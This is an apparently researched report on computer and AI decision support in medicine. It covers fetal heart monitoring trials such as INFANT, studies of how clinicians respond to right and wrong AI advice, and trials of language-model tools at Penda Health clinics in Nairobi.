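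The findings suggest that people examine a new tool more critically than a familiar one. HSSIB found that staff trusted monitors whose appearance, symbols and terms they recognised. Familiarity makes a machine easier to use, but it is not evidence that the output is right. Clinicians may also find it hard to ask their questions while the answers could still make a difference. At one trust, a senior clinician chose the new machines without involving the maternity staff. Another trust put machines in the staff room for midwives to try during their breaks, but the midwives wanted to rest and ignored them.

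Staff would need to know more to use AI-driven CTG. A company might update the software without changing how the screen looks, so a midwife's knowledge of its errors could suddenly be out of date. HSSIB recommended that fetal monitoring leads, which many trusts already had, be responsible for training all maternity staff to use the equipment and for checking their competence.

### The case for monitors

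Staff who prefer continuous monitoring have better reasons than habit. An obstetrician on the American ward had cared for a mother whose baby died after intermittent monitoring. The obstetrician thought she could help a woman recover emotionally from an unwanted caesarean, but not from the death of her baby. She accepted that studies rarely found a benefit from continuous monitoring, but complained that its critics sometimes dismissed the rare disaster.

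Trials do not entirely settle this disagreement. Jepsen and colleagues cite evidence linking CTG to fewer seizures in newborns, though not to fewer stillbirths. But a real reduction in deaths could be too small for trials to detect. If continuous monitoring reduced deaths among low-risk babies from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 women in each group would have, on average, three deaths in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit may still not exist, and the extra caesareans carry risks for many more women.

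Monitors also help with problems that a ward cannot solve by asking midwives to be more attentive. When the team changes during a labour, the next midwife can read the trace instead of relying only on a colleague's memory of the heartbeat. A busy doctor can glance at a screen without finding the patient's notes. Some midwives in the focus groups disliked central screens, but others valued being able to discuss a trace outside the woman's room. Some of the Australian women found it reassuring to hear their baby's heartbeat. One English trust had used its archive for 18 years to review recent cases and teach staff, and the staff supported this.

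The value of CTG depends on what would happen without it. It may add little except a record if a midwife can stay with a low-risk woman and listen at intervals. But when the midwife has to look after someone else, the only alternative to a trace that somebody might glance at may be no monitoring at all. Midwives in the focus groups faced that choice on busy shifts, and responded by using the machine as a babysitter. If a hospital then employed fewer midwives because it had monitors, they would face that choice more often.

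Women may also differ from their doctors in how they weigh a small chance of preventing a death against the risks of surgery. An obstetrician on the American ward said that women's preferences had "almost zero" influence on the method of monitoring. In an earlier survey by De Vries and colleagues, more than 80% of women thought that staff should ask for consent.

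## Trials of computer support for reading fetal heart traces

The monitors on these wards mostly left the reading of the trace to people. Since the 1990s, researchers in Plymouth, England, had been developing software to do some of that reading. The software, called INFANT, was tested in what *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* (2025) calls the largest randomised trial of electronic fetal monitoring to date. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) reported in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* that babies did no better with the software than without it. The reason is disputed, and it affects what to expect from AI-driven CTG.

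The investigators had good reason to expect a benefit. *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2018), the full report of the trial, describes an early study of 38 babies born severely short of oxygen. Of these, 87% had an abnormal trace, compared with 29% of 120 other babies. Staff took an average of 91 minutes to recognise a moderate abnormality and, oddly, 128 minutes to recognise a severe one. A national enquiry in 1999 found poor care in 71% of 567 cases, and the most common problem was misreading the trace.

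Training could help. In another study, 74% of babies in poor condition at birth had received substandard care, and that share fell to 9% after regular audits and compulsory training. But the investigators doubted that hospitals could keep up such intensive teaching. They wanted something that would work just as well at night or in the summer holidays, when wards depend more on inexperienced staff.

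### How INFANT worked

INFANT ran on Guardian, a system that displays the trace and clinical notes at the bedside and on screens elsewhere but does not interpret the trace. Both came from K2 Medical Systems, whose name appears in the Australian midwives' phrase "being K2ed". INFANT checked the signal quality and then measured the baseline, variability, accelerations, decelerations and contractions. It assessed the overall pattern using rules written by its designers. It gave a blue alert if the pattern was mildly abnormal, yellow if moderately abnormal and red if severely abnormal.

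The software did not recommend any action, so after a red alert a midwife still had to decide whether to turn the woman onto her side, reduce a drug that was strengthening the contractions, or call an obstetrician. According to the ISRCTN Registry, clinicians could press a "why" button to see the software's reasoning. This made INFANT much less opaque than a neural network.

In three earlier studies, the Plymouth group had tested the software on recordings of past labours. It interpreted traces as well as expert obstetricians and better than staff had done at the time. In labours that had ended in stillbirth, it recognised an abnormality that required delivery. It did so more than six hours before staff had intervened and more than two hours before the experts would have. These results suggested that the software could save lives, but only if staff on a ward believed its alerts and acted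 on them.

### What the trial did and found

All 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland that used Guardian took part. They recruited 47,062 women between January 2010 and August 2013, all at least 35 weeks pregnant and with clinicians who had already decided on continuous CTG. Guardian randomly assigned each woman to CTG with INFANT's alerts or to CTG without them. The trial therefore tested what the software added to CTG, not whether CTG is better than listening to the fetal heart at intervals.

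Staff knew which women had the software. The investigators chose this design because they wanted to see whether midwives would leave women alone more often if a computer was also checking the trace. They taught staff to use the software but gave no extra training in how to respond to an abnormal trace.

The main outcome combined deaths, brain disturbance serious enough to need cooling treatment, and neonatal unit stays of at least 48 hours among babies born in poor condition. The investigators excluded some women, mostly because their consent forms were missing or incomplete, and analysed data from 46,042 women and their 46,614 babies.

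| Outcome | With INFANT | Without INFANT |
|---|---|---|
| Any poor outcome for the baby | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) |
| Death in labour or within 28 days | 7 | 6 |
| Brain disturbance needing cooling | 18 | 21 |
| Long stay in a neonatal unit | 147 | 144 |
| Caesarean section | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Fetal blood sampling | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Yellow alerts per hour, in women who had any | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Signed entries in Guardian per hour | 4.22 | 4.21 |

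The risk ratio for a poor outcome was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25. The results are compatible with anything from the software preventing about 13 poor outcomes in every 10,000 births to it causing about 18 more. The investigators also asked parents about their children's development at age two, and the average scores were almost identical in the two groups.

Long stays in a neonatal unit made up 85% of the poor outcomes, so the trial provides much more evidence about these than about deaths. Only 13 babies died, or about 3 in 10,000. A trial would need more than 300,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Brocklehurst and colleagues accept that they could not rule out even large differences in deaths, but point out that hospitals would have to use the software in a great many labours to prevent one death.

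The software did affect how staff acted. With it, about one more woman in 125 had fetal blood sampling, in which staff prick the baby's scalp to test the blood for acid. Yellow alerts were also 13% less frequent in the group with the software than in the other group, whose stored traces the investigators later ran through INFANT to find out when it would have raised alerts. They suggest that staff who saw a yellow alert may have dealt with the cause, for example by reducing a drug that was making contractions too frequent, and so prevented further alerts. They had no direct evidence of this.

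The investigators estimated how often staff were in the room by counting how often they signed an entry in Guardian with a thumbprint. The rate was the same in both groups, which is some reassurance that the software did not lead midwives to leave women alone more often. But a midwife who signs an entry may be attending to the screen rather than the woman, so the count cannot show whether the software changed the quality of the support she gave.

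### How often the alerts were right

In the group with the software, about 97% of women had at least one blue alert, 75% had a yellow and 11% had a red, and the median was nine alerts per labour. Even if every baby with a poor outcome in that group had set off a red alert, only about one in 14 labours with a red alert would have ended in a poor outcome.

Philip Steer, an obstetrician on the trial team, reviewed the last red alert in each of 473 readable traces. He judged 58% of these alerts to reflect a valid concern about the baby. In 27% the monitor had picked up the mother's heart rate, in 8% the software had misclassified accelerations, and the other 7% had various causes. An alert could reflect a valid concern without the baby being in danger, so these figures do not conflict with the estimate of one in 14. The review depended on one person's judgement.

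An alert caused by the mother's pulse can still be useful, because the midwife learns from it that the baby is not being monitored. The right response is to adjust the sensor rather than deliver the baby. This helps explain why the median time from the last red alert to the birth was 58 minutes, which would be alarmingly slow if every red alert meant an emergency.

Research midwives at 11 hospitals generally reported that the alerts changed practice little, but said that alarms during the pushing stage sometimes distressed women. A few mentioned colleagues visiting more often to ask about yellow and red alerts. The interviews were informal, and it was hard to separate the effects of INFANT from those of Guardian.

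### Whether staff recognised the danger but failed to act

Brocklehurst and colleagues had expected much poor care to come from failing to recognise abnormal traces. An obstetrician, a midwife and a doctor who specialises in newborn babies reviewed the notes of 71 babies who had a poor outcome and acid in their umbilical cord blood. They judged that better care might have prevented the harm in 14 of 35 cases with the software and 13 of 36 without it. In most of these cases, staff seemed to have recognised the abnormality but then made the wrong decision. The investigators concluded that failure to recognise abnormal traces was not the main cause of poor care.

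If this is right, a more accurate alert would prevent little harm. Suppose a midwife and a registrar (a middle-grade doctor) both see late decelerations, but the registrar decides to wait half an hour because the operating theatre is busy. A red light would give them no new information. A second theatre team would help more, as would a consultant who can say that the baby should not wait.

But the evidence for this conclusion is thin. With about 35 babies in each group, the review could have detected only a very large difference in care. The reviewers knew the babies had done badly, and experts judge the same trace more harshly when they know this. The trial's protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, also called for leaving references to the woman's trial group in the notes. The review left out the thousands of labours that ended well, so the investigators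 could not check how often staff had recognised an abnormal trace in time and acted on it.

The conclusion also depends on the software having helped staff to recognise danger, which a follow-up review gives reason to doubt. Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018), in *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, judged the software's interpretation completely valid in only 24 of 71 babies with a poor outcome (34%). On a scale from 0 (completely invalid) to 10 (completely valid), they scored the interpretation 6 or less for 28 babies. The software missed decelerations in 15 cases, reduced variability in seven and overly frequent contractions in five.

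Steer and colleagues also found substandard care in 45 of the 71 cases. The earlier paper counted 27, presumably because it included only care that might have changed the outcome. They conclude that better recognition is not enough to reduce substandard care. But their totals do not show how often staff received a correct alert and still gave poor care. The 24 fully valid interpretations and the 45 cases of substandard care add up to 69, which is less than 71, so they could all be different babies. Staff also saw no alerts for about half of the babies, who were in the group without the software.

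An inaccurate tool therefore explains the result at least as well as clinicians' failure to act. The two may also be connected, because staff who had seen several red alerts caused by the mother's pulse had reason to hesitate over the next one.

### Whether staff learned from the software

The same midwives and doctors looked after women in both groups. A midwife who saw the software mark a subtle loss of variability on one trace might later notice the same pattern on another without its help. Outcomes could then improve in both groups, and the trial would show no difference between them. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* calls the results questionable for this reason, and adds that staff may have taken more care with everyone because they knew they were in a study.

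The investigators had foreseen that learning might hide a benefit. Only a trial that randomised whole hospitals could have ruled this out, and too few hospitals used Guardian to run one. The investigators argued that learning was unlikely to hide a large benefit, because some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns, would not improve with practice and so would need the alerts each time. This is plausible, but the trial did not identify these clinicians or compare their results with those of their colleagues.

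Other findings give some evidence that staff did not learn enough to hide a benefit. The differences in blood sampling and yellow alerts show that staff behaved differently when they could see the software. Better care might have prevented 38% of poor outcomes, a proportion similar to that in earlier research. If staff in both groups had become much better at reading traces, that proportion should have fallen. The comparison with earlier research is only rough evidence, since reviewers may apply different standards.

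If learning did hide a benefit, hospitals might get it by using the software for training instead of at the bedside. A trial could test this by comparing hospitals that use INFANT in the classroom with hospitals that use it on the ward.

### Whether the alerts needed more information

INFANT's alerts took no account of meconium, the mother's temperature, the progress of labour or whether the baby had grown poorly. Brocklehurst and colleagues thought including these might make the software more useful. *Risk factors for a serious adverse outcome in neonates* explains that a normal trace reliably predicts a good outcome, but an abnormal one is common and only modestly linked to a poor outcome, so the trace alone may not be enough.

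Missing context probably explains some of the unhelpful alerts, but not why the software added nothing overall. Staff knew the missing facts or could look them up, and could combine them with the alert themselves. For example, a midwife could have acted sooner on a moderate alert because the woman also had a fever. Missing context could explain the overall result only if staff were poor at combining alerts with what they knew, or had learned to disregard alerts that so often failed to reflect obvious facts. The trial did not measure either.

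### A trial that also suggested what to do

Another trial partly tested whether staff needed help in deciding how to respond. *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis* (Ayres-de-Campos, Ugwumadu and colleagues, 2010) set out the plan. The trial used Omniview-SisPorto, a program that analyses the trace and raises yellow, orange and red alerts. Unlike INFANT's alerts, these came with written suggestions, though staff still made the decisions. The suggestions were to consider treating the cause or taking a blood sample for an orange alert, and to consider reversing the cause at once or delivering the baby immediately for a red one.

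Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues, in *Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis*, report the results for 7,730 women at five UK hospitals between 2011 and 2014. A computer analysed the signals and raised alerts in one group, while staff interpreted them by eye in the other. The fetal electrocardiogram, a recording of the electrical activity of the baby's heart, was available in both groups, and Brocklehurst and colleagues describe the study as a trial of decision support for women monitored this way.

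The main outcome was metabolic acidosis, a sign of a serious shortage of oxygen. It affected 16 of 3,961 babies (0.40%) with computer analysis and 22 of 3,769 (0.58%) without it, a relative risk of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.31). The software may have prevented almost a third of cases, or more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial was too small because acidosis was much rarer than expected. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall from 2.8% to 1.8%, using a rate from an earlier study at one of the hospitals. They would have needed about 24,000 women in each group, six times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.58% to 0.40%.

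INFANT was about that size and did not find a similar benefit. Among the babies tested, 1.1% had acidosis in the software group and 1.0% in the other group, but about 41% of babies had no usable result. The two trials used different programs, so INFANT's result does not show that Omniview-SisPorto's suggestions are useless. *Intrapartum cardiotocography with and without computer analysis* combined three randomised trials with 54,492 participants and found no significant reduction in acidosis or operations. Most of them must have come from INFANT, so the combined result depends heavily on one program.

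Developers were closely involved in both large trials. INFANT's investigators included the founder of K2 Medical Systems and one of its employees, who both owned shares in it. The University of Porto, which sponsored the other trial and employed several of its researchers, receives royalties from Omniview-SisPorto. The developers stood to gain from a favourable result, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a benefit.

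### What learned models predict, and how well

Since these trials, developers have increasingly turned to models that learn from stored traces. The models' accuracy depends heavily on what they predict, which makes their scores hard to compare. Some assign a trace to a category that clinicians use, others detect a lack of oxygen or a build-up of acid in the blood, and others predict the newborn's condition (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Research progress of artificial intelligence applications in obstetrics*).

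*Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study* (2025) reports some of the highest scores. Its model used data from 22,522 deliveries at 14 hospitals. The model's AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect system) was 0.88 in internal tests and between 0.86 and 0.90 in external tests at three hospitals. The similar results are encouraging, because models often do worse on traces from new hospitals. But the clinical value of these scores depends on which cases the researchers counted as abnormal.

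Models that predict acid in the baby's blood usually score lower. Many and Many describe a deep-learning model that scored about 0.68, comparable to expert clinicians, for predicting a blood pH below 7.20 (a lower pH means more acid). Among the babies tested in INFANT, the average pH was 7.24 and more than 11% were below 7.15, yet only 0.7% of all the babies in the trial had a poor outcome. A model could therefore predict pH perfectly and still raise alarms for many babies who would be fine.

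*Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia* (2026) describes a simpler statistical model that scored 0.76. It used the total area of the decelerations, which reflects their depth and length, together with facts about the labour. Its sensitivity was 73.5% and its specificity 67.2%. It would have detected about 110 of the 149 babies with too much acid in their blood and raised about 2,770 false alarms among the other 8,431, so about 4% of its alarms would have been right. Of the babies for whom it gave no alarm, 99.3% did not have the condition, compared with 98.3% of all the babies.

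Adding a fast heart rate to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.77, but would have led to about 760 fewer false alarms and about 11 more missed babies. The AUROC does not show whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it does not account for the harm of a missed baby or an unnecessary operation.

OxSys, the Oxford system that clinicians discussed in interviews, has also had difficulty improving on current practice. According to *Rapid detection of fetal compromise using input length invariant deep learning* (2024), version 1.5 did not, in a retrospective study, detect babies in trouble significantly better than clinicians had. This doesn't rule out an improvement in later versions.

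### What tests on stored traces leave out

The stored traces researchers choose can differ from those a model would have to read on a ward. Breda, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Fetal Acidemia Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used only births with a good signal in the last 30 minutes, which restricted their data to vaginal births. Excluding caesareans removes many of the labours in which staff were most worried. On a ward, the software would have to read traces from those labours, as well as poor signals.

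Breda and colleagues tested their network on 50 samples, half from babies with signs of distress and half from babies without. With 25 of each, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.89, which covers both a poor model and a very good one. A balanced test also doesn't show how common false alarms would be on a real ward, where serious harm is rare.

GE HealthCare's *Evaluating AI approaches for fetal heart rate interpretation* tests whether experts would accept software's reading of each feature of a trace. On 800 stored traces from five American hospitals, the software's acceptance rate was within the permitted 15 percentage points of clinicians' on four of the five main features, including the baseline and decelerations, but not on the length of contractions. That margin was generous, and the clinicians set a low standard, since the experts accepted only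 69% of their readings of the baseline and 43% of their readings of contraction frequency. GE HealthCare describes the model as research that may never become a product, and did not study its effect on decisions or on mothers and babies.

### Use on wards and effects on babies

Some hospitals already use computer analysis of traces during labour, although the randomised trials have not shown that it benefits babies. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* discusses products including Omniview-SisPorto, PeriWatch Vigilance and IntelliSpace Perinatal. Many and Many say that AI-based CTG has not entered routine practice.

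Zhang and colleagues, like Many and Many, consider it still unproven that learned models improve outcomes. Many and Many argue that producing another score is often easier than knowing how to act on it. The hardest decisions involve traces that are neither clearly normal nor clearly abnormal, where an unreliable score could lead to an unnecessary caesarean.

An outcome trial of a learned model would face many of INFANT's difficulties. Serious harm is still rare, and staff who saw the model's alerts for one woman might read the next woman's trace differently. Randomising whole hospitals would reduce this carry-over, but would require many hospitals because women at the same hospital share its staff and habits. Researchers could also take a sample of alerts, including some from labours that ended well, and record whether staff had already noticed the problem and what they did next. INFANT's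 investigators could examine this only for babies with poor outcomes.

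## Experiments on how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

The outcome trials compared labours with and without alerts, so they could not show what a midwife thought before an alert appeared or whether the alert changed the midwife's mind. Experiments can show this because the researchers know the right answer to each case and can ask participants for an opinion before and after the advice.

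### How to measure reliance

In the standard design, a clinician reads a case and records an answer. The researchers then show the clinician advice from an AI, often with deliberate errors in some of it, and the clinician records a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the same design in older research on advice between people, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do.

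Researchers plant errors because a good tool makes too few to study. If a tool is wrong in one case in twenty, a participant who reads 40 cases will see about two mistakes. But if researchers plant a dozen, participants get wrong advice far more often than they would from a good tool, and the planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

A study can tell which clinicians were misled only if it records their answers before they see the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation that gave trainee doctors deliberately wrong AI interpretations of breast images. The simulation counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so the count includes any trainee who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

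Even with a first answer, counting how often people switch to the AI's answer does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the clinician adopted the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

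Plainer names for these are the correction rate and the resistance rate. A low correction rate means under-reliance, and a low resistance rate means over-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, because these do not clearly show reliance on the AI, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out.

In an invented example, a clinician and an AI assess the same 100 cases. Alone, the clinician gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. The clinician then sees the AI's answers, and both rates are 50%.

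| Who was right at first | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 10 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The advice has helped the clinician, but the two together do worse than the AI alone. With perfect use of the advice they would get 90. If the two rates are equal, each has to reach two thirds for the pair to match the AI.

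A clinician who copied the AI would also get 80, with a correction rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a clinician is still thinking. It can even make copying look like the best policy, although a clinician who copies gets all ten of the cases wrong that they would have got right without the AI.

### Wrong advice about images

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how far wrong advice could mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

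| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with right ones, so the drop includes the loss of whatever help the right suggestions gave. They therefore do not measure how often radiologists resisted wrong advice. Users on a real ward might also lose confidence in a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, at least if they found out about its mistakes.

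*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers assessed brain scans, with and without AI, when the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

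The least and most experienced readers had started with the same score on these scans, so the difference was in how they responded to the AI. With 30 readings in each group, this is only suggestive. Responses to false findings also don't show whether experienced readers ignored the AI when it was right, which matters because a reader who never changes an answer has a perfect resistance rate but a correction rate of zero.

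Warnings and explanations may offer less protection against wrong advice than expected. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even when told that the system was unreliable. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with advice from AI models that were systematically biased. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the advice made their diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation can reveal a bias only if the clinician understands it and has time to think about it.

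### Doctors using language models

Researchers have since turned to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. These models can discuss a whole case and give reasons, whereas the earlier tools produced a rating or a mark on an image.

*AI Consilium* summarises two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues in which some doctors could use GPT-4. In the first, doctors with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, on decisions about patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either than with conventional resources, but did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

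The invented example shows how this could happen without doctors being foolish or lazy. A doctor who corrects half of their own errors has learned something from the advice. But if the AI is more accurate to begin with, the doctor can reject its correct answers in more cases than they catch its mistakes.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before and after advice, which let them measure how right and wrong advice changed those answers. They built CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages to support its answers. Forty-six doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a doctor chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that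 answer, and then made a final choice. CORA's wrong answers were mistakes the system made itself rather than errors planted by the researchers.

Their counts make it possible to fill in the same table as before for all 736 decisions.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
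| Total | 736 | 608 |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of these decisions. Perfect use of its advice would have brought the doctors to 94%. Their correction rate was 64.3% and their resistance rate was 64.6%. If they had simply copied CORA, they would have resisted none of its errors.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. The table suggests this effect was small. Doctors corrected none of the 44 wrong answers on which CORA was also wrong, and they should have corrected some if a second look helped much by itself. But those questions were probably harder, and CORA's wrong answers may have led doctors away from the right ones.

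What the doctors did next was closely related to whether they thought the cited passages supported CORA's answer. When they were wrong at first and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, compared with 34% if they thought none did. But when they were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

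Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look well founded even when it contains no evidence for that answer. This is plausible, but the study did not vary the citations at random. Doctors judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded might have read the passages more generously. The crucial comparison also involves only 48 decisions.

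The finding still matters for rules that depend on clinicians reviewing the basis for advice, such as the US exemption for some decision-support software. These doctors could see the basis, with relevant sentences highlighted, and had to judge every passage before they could continue. Even so, they changed 15 right answers to wrong ones that seemed to have support.

Training may not prevent this kind of mistake either, because a doctor who knows that language models make mistakes can still fail to recognise a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate even though they had received training in AI.

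### Language models in working clinics

The clinicians' answers in these experiments did not affect anyone's health. Some of the best evidence from real consultations comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult to its electronic records. This tool sends a patient's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and returns advice.

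Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 consultations from the summer of 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. The clinicians' notes from before and after the advice served as their first and final answers. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%). One of its odder mistakes was to read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

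Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice. In 362 cases, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan although the AI had given helpful guidance. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that clinicians were more than twice as likely to follow bad advice as good.

A less alarming explanation for much of the difference could be that clinicians were generally reluctant to revise their notes. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of the consultations. When the researchers re-examined the 37 recommendations that reviewers had called major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changes nothing will seem to have followed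 that sort of harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan.

Penda then changed the tool to check notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red light. In a study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Most of the researchers were from Penda and OpenAI. The study was a quality-improvement project and did not settle whether patients got better.

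*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the system and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

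Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others, so an unusually high or low failure rate there would distort the raw comparison. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

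The AI tool clearly improved clinicians' notes. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But they could copy its suggestions into the record, so better notes do not necessarily mean better reasoning or care. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Some of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

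A small average effect can include large benefits for a few patients. Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child with a heart defect who would "have just gone home" without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The trial would have needed far more patients to measure how often the tool makes such a difference.

The trial's most informative evidence on reliance comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts. A panel of family doctors judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought that 716 of the clinicians' decisions were not clinically justified. At least 634 of these must have concerned advice the panel considered appropriate, so the main problem was apparently under-reliance.

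The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. A clinical officer might know that a patient cannot pay for a test, or might have given advice in the room without typing it, and reviewers who see only the notes would miss this. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study to avoid this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Doctors who examined and treated the same patients judged both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

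Experiments that plant errors in the advice mainly reveal over-reliance, while the red alerts in Nairobi point mainly to under-reliance. These findings are compatible because an experiment on wrong advice can only show people following it or resisting it. Experiments also make participants attend to the advice, as when the dermatology study required a judgement on every citation, whereas a clinician in an ordinary 11-minute consultation can leave a red alert for later and never return to it. A tool whose red alerts are almost always right could therefore do more harm because they are easy to ignore than because they are occasionally wrong.

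### When the AI is much more accurate

As the AI gets better, it matters more that doctors fail to improve on it. A study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on various hard reasoning tasks, including real cases from an emergency department. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) nonetheless advised using such models as an aid until researchers had tested them prospectively.

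In October 2026 Microsoft reported a larger gap in the same journal. Its system, MAI-DxO, receives each case in stages. It decides what to ask the patient, then orders tests and revises its ideas as results arrive. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a coordinating program runs a simulated panel of clinical experts who work on the case together. An earlier account, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), suggests that this coordination explains only part of the system's success, since OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% without it.

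EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports how MAI-DxO compared with individual physicians on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, physicians using textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
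| Emergency department | 80% | 47% |

The two measures of reliance give a rough idea of how doctors and the AI would do together, which these scores do not show. If the errors of the AI and of a doctor with references were independent on the very hard cases, then in 100 cases both would be right in about 30, only the AI in 53, only the doctor in 6 and neither in 11. A doctor who corrected their own errors and resisted the AI's at the rates in the dermatology study would finish with about 68 right answers. That is nearly twice the 36 the doctor would get alone, but 15 fewer than the AI's 83.

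A doctor who kept all 6 of those right answers would beat the AI only by rejecting its correct advice no more than 5 times in 53. Few people could be that selective. The doctor could add even less if doctors tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

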